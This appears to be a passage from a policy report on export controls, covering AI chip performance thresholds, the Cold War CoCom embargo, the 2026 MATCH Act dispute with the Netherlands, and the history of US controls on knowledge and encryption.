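If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 758 chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example needed about 25 times as many, so training it on these chips would take more than six years. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, almost three times the limit.

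An aggregate threshold largely solves the main problem with MTOPS limits because it counts the combined performance of small machines. Officials in the 1990s would have struggled to apply one, since they would have had to count desktop computers scattered across a country. AI clusters are easier to count because they are fewer and much larger. But the new limit depends on data-centre operators reporting honestly who their customers are, which an inspector cannot confirm by examining the chips.

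### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures only how fast a chip can calculate. It does not account for how much memory the chip has, how quickly the chip can move data to and from that memory (its memory bandwidth), how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, or how well its software runs. Memory bandwidth is the most important omission, because a processor has to read all of a language model's active weights for each token it generates.

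| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |

Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read the weights about 48 times a second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The H20's limit is 57 tokens a second, so it is faster at this task, although the H100's TPP is almost seven times higher.

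The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because reading the weights once can produce a token for every user. At two operations per weight, each token takes 140 billion operations, so the H20's processor can produce at most about 1,060 tokens a second, while the H100's can produce about 7,060. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 with more than about 22 simultaneous users. Long conversations would raise that number, since the chip must also read a stored record of each conversation.

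Training resembles the case with many users, because the chips process large batches of text together. TPP is therefore a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training, but it can badly understate the chip's value for inference. This gap matters more now that most AI compute goes to inference. Developers also have their models generate many answers during post-training, so chips with fast memory can help improve a model as well as run it.

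The data-centre limit has the same weakness. Its 12 million TPP allows 758 H100s or 5,067 H20s, and the H20s together have about eight times the memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that mainly wanted to serve customers from abroad could get far more capacity within the limit by renting the nominally weaker H20s.

American officials have started to take memory into account. In April 2025, they required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection bandwidth. When BIS relaxed its review of some sales to China in January 2026, it set limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for total memory bandwidth. Adding metrics makes a rule harder to avoid, but it also makes the rule harder to understand and gives chip designers another limit to design around.

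### Are thresholds worth keeping?

The best argument for a threshold is that companies can tell whether the rule covers their products. An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP in a minute, a customs officer can check it, and a designer knows the rule before spending years on a product. Thresholds also reduce paperwork. After the United States raised its limits in 1996, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO.

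Judging each buyer, the main alternative to performance thresholds, did not work well on its own. From 1996 to 2000, exporters to tier 3 countries had to decide whether a customer was civilian or military. This was particularly difficult in China, where many state companies had military ties. In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine over 17 computers that had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. American inspectors could sometimes visit a computer after delivery to confirm its location, but they could not tell from a visit how it was being used.

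A threshold can also be useful without denying anyone a capability. Goodman and colleagues argued that the United States benefits when rivals need more money, effort and time to get technology. By that standard, the threshold that allowed the H20 partly succeeded for training, since a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match one H100's TPP. It was much less successful for inference.

The strongest objection to a fixed threshold is that it becomes outdated. Officials in the 1990s raised their threshold to follow the market, but BIS kept the 4,800 TPP threshold for chips after 2023 while new processors exceeded it by growing margins. Keeping the threshold fixed makes sense if the aim is to hold China at a fixed level, but consumer products will eventually exceed it too. Better algorithms also make each permitted chip more useful, so a cluster just below 12 million TPP will be able to do more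 in two years than it can today.

Goodman and colleagues' test needs one change before regulators apply it to AI. Its lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer the target can get, but a country with a few excellent chips cannot train or serve advanced models on a large scale. The lower bound should instead be the total compute that the target can make or buy without American permission, which officials would need to estimate regularly. Their predecessors rarely did such work even for single computers. In 2002, GAO was still asking for the assessments of foreign supply and military use that Congress had required in the 1998 defence act.

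Other supplier countries also have to accept the threshold. When the United States wanted to raise the supercomputer limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan objected, and the two countries settled on 1,500. In 2002, the United States raised its threshold without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, and State Department officials warned that this could make it harder to reach consensus on other controls.

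## Denial by a group of countries: CoCom and its lessons

A country that controls only part of the supply of a technology can deny it to another country only if the other suppliers also refuse to sell. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, compared acting alone to "damming half the river", according to *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an article by Galeev and Sastry in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The longest attempt to act jointly was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

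### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17. Representatives met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of technologies that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists covered computers, software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery, power-generating equipment and, in the early years, typewriters.

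CoCom was not based on a treaty. Lind and Mastanduno explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it remained a "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on the lists of controlled goods together, but each government enforced them at home with its own licensing officers. Only the United States also controlled re-exports. If a company in a neutral country bought a French machine and resold it to Moscow, French export law did not cover the resale.

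A CoCom member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item that no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. During the détente of the 1970s, when East-West tension eased, exceptions ran into the thousands each year. In one case, the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, other members did too.

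China faced a stricter embargo under a related body called ChinCom. According to Galeev and Sastry, CoCom was meant for a long competition with another superpower, while ChinCom punished China for fighting in the Korean War. They also say that Chinese policy discussions of today's chip controls tend to refer to ChinCom. That may help explain why few people in Beijing believe American assurances that the controls have narrow, military aims.

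CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia, India and South Africa, and is not aimed at any particular country. Members keep a common list of controlled items, but each government decides alone whether to approve a sale. EUV scanners are on the list, for example, but a member could approve the sale of one to China without breaking any Wassenaar rule.

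Russia has also obstructed updates to the list, and China is not a member. The United States has therefore negotiated its chip controls with one or a few governments at a time, which takes longer than a single CoCom decision in Paris. Chinese companies used the gap between the American and allied announcements to stockpile chips, chemicals and DUV scanners.

### Foreign availability

An embargo achieves little if the target can buy comparable items from suppliers outside the controls, a condition called foreign availability. Both the quality and the quantity of those items matter, because an embargo still has some effect if outside suppliers can meet only part of the target's needs.

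A government that finds a controlled product is available from an outside supplier can drop the control, persuade the supplier to join it, or keep the control and let its own companies lose the business. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers even though, as The Economist put it in 1984, "they could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". When Washington was stricter than its partners, American companies lost sales to European and Japanese ones, and the Soviet military still obtained advanced technology.

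The outside supplier can also be one of the target's own companies, which an embargo shields from foreign competition. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese firms' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Sales share is a poor measure of quality, however. Chinese cleaning tools may match foreign ones long before Chinese lithography scanners do, so officials have to assess foreign availability separately for each type of machine.

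### From products to know-how

In 1976, a Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the United States was controlling the wrong thing. The Bucy Report stated that "Technology is not science and it is not products", and defined technology as the specific know-how a country needs to design and manufacture a product.

A country gains more by learning to make computers than by buying a hundred of them, because it can then produce hundreds every year and improve the design, while the purchased machines will wear out. The Defense Department therefore drew up a Military Critical Technologies List in the late 1970s, organised around fifteen broad areas such as software, sensors, advanced optics and underwater systems.

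The new approach made controls much harder to limit. Officials can check whether a particular computer is going to a hospital or an air force, but the know-how for making computers serves both. Bucy's group also wanted to control computers in ordinary commercial use, arguing that they increased the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to develop and exploit advanced technology. That argument could justify restricting almost anything modern.

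American policy towards China reflects Bucy's reasoning, since it restricts chipmaking machines and their maintenance as well as finished chips. Controls on know-how also raise old disputes about scientific secrecy, which the next section covers.

### How much did CoCom delay the Soviet Union?

Nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have achieved without CoCom. The evidence consists mostly of American officials' estimates, which Lind and Mastanduno collect.

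Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and his figure covers the whole lead, not just the part the controls produced.

The department later made another estimate from the Farewell documents, which came from an engineer in Directorate T, the part of the KGB that collected foreign technology. It calculated that Soviet acquisitions had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If so, the Soviet Union made about 16 years of progress in ten. The documents are strong evidence of what the KGB wanted and obtained, but weaker evidence of what Soviet factories did with it. The department also favoured strict controls.

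These two estimates are hard to reconcile. If the lead shrank steadily from 11 years in 1975 to 5 in 1985, it was still about nine years in 1978, nearly twice the top of Mountain's range. The officials may have been measuring different things. A country can be three years behind in making a laboratory sample of a chip, six behind in putting it into a missile and ten behind in mass-producing it. An estimate of a lead is therefore of little use unless its author says which of these it measures.

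The CIA's best-known figure comes from its deputy director, John McMahon, who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained some 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviets had. This does not mean that 75 per cent of Soviet military technology came from the West. The figure includes material that the intelligence services collected openly as well as material they stole. It does not measure how well CoCom worked, because it leaves out everything that the Soviets tried and failed to get.

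Of the four verdicts, only Philip Hanson's comes from a scholar rather than an official. In *Trade and Technology in Soviet-Western Relations* (1981), he concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay their development. He wrote before the Farewell documents became available.

CoCom probably delayed Soviet military electronics, but the size of the delay is unknown, and it seems to have shrunk when enforcement was poor. The CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons.

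### The delay that the Soviet economy caused

A country that is behind needs time to obtain a technology and more time to put it to use. Suppose controls add two years to obtaining a machine, and the country's factories then need eight years to master it. The country is ten years behind, but lifting the controls would save it only two. If a better-run economy can master the machine in one year, the same controls account for two of its three years' delay.

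The Soviet chemical industry could take a long time to master equipment even when Western companies supplied it. Soviet plant managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Hanson found that the imports led to continued dependence instead of self-sufficiency.

Central planning explains much of this. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology could make them miss a quota. They also had few direct links with suppliers in other industries. Soviet archives show that officials competed for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

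Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. They are probably right, but the two causes are partly linked. A smuggled machine usually arrives without training, spare parts or a repair contract, so an embargo can also lengthen the time factories need to master it.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

CoCom's most famous failure involved machine tools. In the early 1980s, two Japanese companies, Toshiba Machine and the trading company Itochu, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and the computer controls to run them. CoCom's rules clearly prohibited the sale.

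Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests. It reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of the rules. The French government justified the sale by saying the machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits and that CoCom "did not work very well."

The equipment went directly to the Soviet Union under licensing paperwork that misdescribed it, whereas smugglers usually sent restricted goods through third countries. Norway's trade ministry listed its part of the order as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's listed the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. The suppliers continued to update and adjust the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. The equipment ended up at a Leningrad shipyard that made submarine propellers.

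In 1987, American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had far more sophisticated propellers than the Soviet Union had made before. An investigation led to Toshiba and Kongsberg, and the United States punished both. Galeev and Sastry write that no other evasion of CoCom drew such a strong American response, even though smuggled computers had directly helped Soviet missile and aircraft design. They attribute the severity partly to how blatant the sale was and partly to American fears of Japanese competition.

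The machines may have made the submarines quieter, but this is less certain than the usual story suggests. Galeev and Sastry, like Lind and Mastanduno, state the link as fact without testing it. The link is plausible, because a more accurately cut propeller makes less noise and the machines arrived a few years before the discovery. But the Soviets had also bought similar French machines. Propellers are also only one source of a submarine's noise, and the Soviet fleet had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before these machines were in use. The sale probably helped the shipyard make better propellers, but it cannot explain the whole improvement.

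The affair is much better evidence about enforcement. CoCom's members had identified the right machines and agreed to control them, but the equipment still passed through the licensing systems of two member governments, and nobody found out for about five years.

### Three lessons and a more favourable reading

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China.

They first argue that a narrow embargo tends to grow. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members limited it to goods of clear military significance. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians were outraged that some of the Soviet army's trucks came from a factory with Western equipment, and industrial machinery that had seemed harmless became a political issue. A Chinese spy balloon over the United States prompted a smaller expansion of controls in 2023,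 when Washington added six Chinese aerospace firms to the Entity List. Each addition gives officials more licences to process and allies another reason to object.

They also argue that target countries obtain much of what they want. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, including some 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. American and West German firms helped the Soviets build their most advanced chip factory. China uses similar methods and some new ones, such as cyberattacks and renting chips, and its companies are much better than Soviet ones were at using what they obtain.

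Their last lesson is that controls divide allies. After Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. It also applied them to European companies, some of which were working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and honour their contracts, and the embargo barely affected the Soviet Union.

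Galeev and Sastry sound more positive, writing that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes", worked. Yet they describe the same smuggling and quarrels, and later call the results mixed. Much of the disagreement arises because the two pairs judge CoCom by different standards. CoCom failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but it may well have succeeded if its purpose was to help the West keep a technological lead.

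They differ more clearly on what to do next. Galeev and Sastry want stronger multilateral institutions and better tracking, perhaps through a registry of each exported AI chip's location. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal successor to CoCom because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China, and some might refuse to join. Their objection is convincing about membership, since even in 1949 many governments would join only an informal body. It does not apply to a chip registry, which the United States could start without asking other countries to name China as a target.

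James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more dismissive and treats export controls as a relic in *The End of Export Controls* (2023). CoCom's history alone cannot support so strong a conclusion, because the embargo probably slowed its target even though it leaked.

### Where the comparison with China breaks down

Most of the differences between the two cases make controls harder to maintain now:

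| | The Soviet bloc under CoCom | China today |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | At most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade | The largest trading partner of several key suppliers |
| Use of foreign technology | Factories struggled to master and spread it | Companies adapt it and often compete at the frontier |
| Retaliation | Few ways to hurt Western industry | Can restrict critical minerals |
| Foreign expertise | Very few foreign engineers | Recruits from companies such as ASML and TSMC |
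| Allies' view of the threat | Military alliances formed against it | Varies widely, and is weaker in Europe |
| Coordination | Decisions applied to all members at once | Separate deals with different dates and rules |

CoCom's members quarrelled repeatedly over the Soviet market, even though it accounted for a small share of trade and most of their companies could have done without it. ASML, by comparison, earned 19 per cent of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026.

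Controls on AI chips are in one respect harder to evade than CoCom's were. The Soviet Union could gain a lot from a few milling machines, while a company training a leading AI model needs thousands of chips. Smuggling that many is still possible. Lind and Mastanduno quote a warning that an AI chip usually fits in a shoebox, so smugglers could move enough of them to build a supercomputer.

We also cannot learn from the Soviet case how export controls affect a capable competitor. Soviet factories seldom innovated under any conditions, so the CoCom period cannot be used to test whether scarcity speeds up innovation.

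### Mastanduno and Hanson as reading

Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is the book to read on CoCom as a political bargain. Chapter 4 deals with the narrow embargo of the 1960s, and chapters 3 and 7 with American attempts to widen it. It has data on exceptions and discusses the Toshiba sale, but it came out two years before CoCom ended. Hanson's 1981 book covers neither the pipeline dispute nor the Toshiba sale, but it is more useful on what happened after technology reached the Soviet Union, particularly in the chemical industry.

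Mastanduno is the place to start on whether allies will cooperate, and Hanson on whether an embargo slows its target. Mastanduno also co-wrote *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which relies heavily on his earlier book, so the two works do not independently support the same lessons. *Ally Versus Ally* (1987), by Antony Blinken, later US secretary of state, is a book about the pipeline dispute.

### The MATCH Act

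In December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would test how much allied consent still matters. Lawmakers from both parties had introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act that April, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The act's purpose is to make allied controls on chipmaking equipment as strict as American ones.

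Maintenance is the main gap between American and allied controls. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, including machines their governments would no longer let them sell, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Engineers who keep a scanner running supply know-how as well as parts, and the transfer of know-how was Bucy's concern.

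According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the April version of the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to any buyer in China. Lawmakers removed the original version's ban on one type of etching tool. The bill would also require licences for equipment, spare parts and servicing for five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC), and officials would refuse these licences by default. The restrictions would extend to the companies' affiliates, partly because a Chinese firm can buy a machine for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one.

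Under the April text, allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would expand the foreign direct product rule to impose its own controls on their companies. Later accounts give a longer period. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article opposing the measure, reports that the Senate's version allows 150 days plus a single waiver of up to 90 days, and the House's allows 240. The Hindustan Times article gives eight months, or about 240 days. If the period began on 31 December 2026, 150 days would end on 30 May 2027 and 240 days on 28 August.

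The Dutch government has blocked ASML from exporting EUV scanners to China since 2019, and it extended its controls to the company's best DUV machines in 2023. In September 2024, it also took over the licensing of two older DUV models, which Washington had handled until then. Each time, though, the Netherlands used its own law, even if it acted under American pressure.

The MATCH Act met much more resistance. By June 2026, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short time to discuss it (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). The government formally rejected the bill in November, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the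 Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He said ASML might be unable to do any business in China. The European Union also objected, and Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at a summit in mid-December.

Supporters of the bill reply that years of negotiation have left the maintenance gap open while Chinese companies bought many DUV scanners. Opponents say that sales to China pay for much of the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. A servicing ban could also backfire. A pseudonymous lithography specialist cited in the Hindustan Times article predicted that a Chinese toolmaker would probably take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and take some scanners apart to study them. That is one person's prediction, but it describes the kind of transfer that Bucy wanted to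 prevent.

A law that a president cannot easily reverse might make the American request that allies give up sales more credible, even though it makes the negotiation less flexible. Allies have little reason to agree if they think Washington will trade away its own restrictions. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of design software and Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then allowed them again, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals. Amuse on X argues, however, that Trump should be able to offer allies concessions without a deadline from Congress.

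On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). China had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Scott's approval was the last needed from congressional leaders, according to people familiar with the talks (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act was likely to become law, but it had not yet passed and the final text was not public.

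Eastland's sources also said negotiators had softened the servicing provisions. Foreign toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. This could spare ASML some of the cost, depending on how often officials grant permission. It does not settle the Dutch objection about sovereignty, because a Dutch company would still need Washington's permission to repair a Dutch machine in a Chinese factory. In the pipeline dispute, European governments rejected a similar claim of authority over their companies.

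## Controls on knowledge and code

Governments have tried to restrict knowledge since the start of the Cold War and have found it much harder than restricting machines. For example, when ASML's engineers service a scanner in China, a customs officer can stop the spare parts they bring but not their know-how.

Information is hard to control because it is easy to copy and people can carry it across borders in their heads. A single leak can make it available to everyone. The First Amendment to the US Constitution is a further obstacle for American officials because it protects speech, which includes scientific papers and lectures and may include computer programs. American courts are especially reluctant to allow a "prior restraint", which prevents publication rather than punishing it afterwards.

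### Export control as a way to regulate knowledge

The main history, *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (Daniels and Krige, 2022), argues that classification, or marking information as secret, was not the most important way the United States controlled knowledge after 1945. Classification mostly applies to information that the government owns or pays for. An export control can also cover an unclassified blueprint that a private company drew at its own expense.

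American officials first tried asking for voluntary restraint, while some senators wanted to extend the Espionage Act to radar. The Export Control Act of 1949 then gave the Commerce Department authority over technical knowledge as well as goods. The controls mainly affected businesses in the 1950s and 1960s, and officials later applied them more systematically to universities. Policymakers called the area between secrecy and openness the "grey zone".

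Marino (2024), whose review has the same title as Daniels and Krige's book, calls the book groundbreaking. Seven of its ten chapters cover the period after 1970. She notes that it relies mainly on published government sources and the internal records of departments such as Defense and Commerce, and suggests more research on how companies, scientists and universities bargained behind the scenes.

A more critical review, Phenomenal World's *Cold Controls* (2023), objects that the book separates military from economic motives too neatly. In 1949, for instance, the dispute that nearly defeated the Export Control Act was about edible fats and oils, and President Truman wanted the act partly to hold down prices. The review also says the book neglects the movement of production abroad. That is a significant gap in a history of knowledge, because a company that opens a foreign factory has to teach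 people there how to run it.

Pillar's *Export Controls and the Junction of Economics and National Security* points out that the book's account ends in 2020, so readers need other sources on the chip controls. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, an article by the book's authors in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses them briefly. It highlights the part of the October 2022 rules that restricts people, under which American citizens and permanent residents need permission to support advanced chip factories in China, even if they ship nothing there.

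### Foreign colleagues and open research

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose a chip company in Texas employs a Chinese citizen on a work visa. If a colleague shows her a controlled manufacturing recipe, the company may need the same licence as if it had emailed the recipe to Shanghai. It would not need a licence if she were a permanent resident of the United States.

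This rule, applied strictly, would make much university research impossible, because American laboratories have many foreign students. The conflict became public in August 1982, when researchers withdrew more than a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department objected. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that the Soviet Union had gained a great deal from Western technology, but that very little of this gain came from universities or open scientific exchange.

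President Reagan largely accepted the panel's reasoning in a 1985 directive, NSDD-189. Under the directive, the government should restrict federally funded fundamental research only by classifying it. Export regulations now also exempt fundamental research, which they define as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

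The exemption covers results that researchers intend to publish, but not laboratory equipment, or controlled information that a company supplies for the project. A university can also lose the exemption by letting a sponsor veto publication. A professor's paper on a new AI training method is therefore outside the controls, while a company's unpublished method may be subject to them. But the regulations also exempt published information, so the company can usually remove an unclassified method from the controls by publishing it, which means the controls work best when the owner also wants secrecy.

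### Born secret

Nuclear weapons are an exception to this tolerance of publication. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about their design or manufacture is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In principle, the doctrine covers even a bomb design that a private citizen works out from library books.

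The government tested the doctrine in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used unclassified sources and interviews to write an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In March, federal judge Robert Warren stopped the magazine from printing it. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but feared that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

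The ban lasted about six months. On 16 September, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

The case shows that a judge may order prior restraint if the danger seems great enough, but that the order cannot stop other people from reaching the same conclusions. Even so, the publication did not let readers build a hydrogen bomb, because they still needed nuclear material and an industry to process it.

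### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the United States controlled most encryption products as munitions, on the same list as tanks and missiles. The State Department issued export licences with advice from the NSA. Because the NSA intercepts foreign communications, it had an interest in keeping other countries from getting strong encryption.

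This caused little trouble while the main users were armies and diplomats. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Banks, software companies and ordinary computer users could now use encryption much more widely. In 1992, the government agreed to let companies export mass-market software fairly easily if it used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

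Each bit of a key can be 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The simplest attack is to try them all:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys. A thousand machines of this speed could try every 56-bit key in 20 hours, but a billion would take about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, which is hundreds of times the age of the universe.

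Attacks in the 1990s confirmed that the permitted keys were weak. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by Netscape's web browser in eight days. In 1998, privacy campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. An intelligence agency could presumably have done it faster. As computers improved, the performance thresholds for exporting them became too strict, while the fixed limit on key length meant that the encryption products companies could export got easier to break every year.

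Netscape responded by making two browsers, a 128-bit version for North America and a 40-bit version for the rest of the world. The weaker version gave foreign customers good reason to buy from someone else. A George Washington University survey in 1999 found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

### PGP, Clipper and Bernstein

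In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. People soon posted it on the internet, and copies spread abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating Zimmermann for possible illegal export, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, anyone with a home computer could use the program, and convicting him would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

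The rules also treated the same code differently depending on the medium. In 1994, the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with printed source code, but then refused to let him export that code on a floppy disk. The following year, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which a reader abroad could scan and turn back into a working program.

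The Clinton administration tried another approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Its 80-bit key was far stronger than the export limit allowed, but two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to recover the key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to the calls. The scheme was voluntary in the United States, and officials offered easier export as an incentive.

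Each Clipper chip sent a block of data that let police identify the chip and recover the key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could generate false blocks until one passed the check. There are only 65,536 possible checksums, so this took about 42 minutes on average with his equipment. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the police could not read. Few customers wanted the chip even before Blaze's discovery, and the plan failed.

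Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and later that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999, an appeal panel agreed by two votes to one.

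EFF credits its challenge with helping to establish that "code is speech", but the precedent is weaker than that suggests, because the appeal court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. Another appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether the export controls violated it. A court can accept that a program is speech and still allow the government to regulate what the program does.

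### Liberalisation and what it left behind

At the end of 1996, the government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop ways for officials to recover keys. In 1998, the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products. Since January 2000, companies have been able to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. People could also post publicly available source code online if they notified the government.

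Bernstein's victory probably contributed to this retreat, since the White House announced the last change four months after the panel's ruling. But software companies had also lobbied for years, foreign products were multiplying, and online shopping needed strong encryption. The controls may have let the NSA easily read foreign traffic for several more years. Nobody outside government can measure that benefit, but some of the harms became public much later.

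In March 2015, researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Old export rules had imposed a 512-bit limit on the RSA public keys used to set up a connection, and many websites still supported these short keys so that old browsers could connect. An attacker between a browser and a website could secretly change the browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the export version. Because of a programming error, some browsers then accepted the weak key even though they had not asked for it.

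The attacker could break a 512-bit key in about seven hours by renting computers for roughly $100, and many websites kept the same weak key for a long time. Roughly a third of secure websites with certificates that browsers trusted still supported the export mode, including the NSA's. Two months later, a related attack called Logjam exploited another leftover export mode. By then the United States had allowed exports of strong encryption for 15 years, and the weak modes were endangering Americans as well as foreigners.

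### *Crypto* and *Privacy on the Line*

Steven Levy's *Crypto* (2001) is a journalist's narrative about the mathematicians, programmers and officials who fought over encryption. Levy's sympathies are clear from the subtitle, *How the Code Rebels Beat the Government*. *Privacy on the Line* (1998, expanded edition 2007), by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, is a policy study that covers wiretapping and intelligence as well as encryption, so it is more useful for understanding what the government feared losing.

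Diffie is also a main character in Levy's history and campaigned against the controls, so neither book is neutral. Levy is the better starting point for the order of events, and Diffie and Landau's later edition is better for writing about policy. Both books predate the 2015 attacks.

### Model weights on the control list

BIS first put model weights on the Commerce Control List in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091, covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would have been exempt, because training it on ten trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would have put it over the limit.

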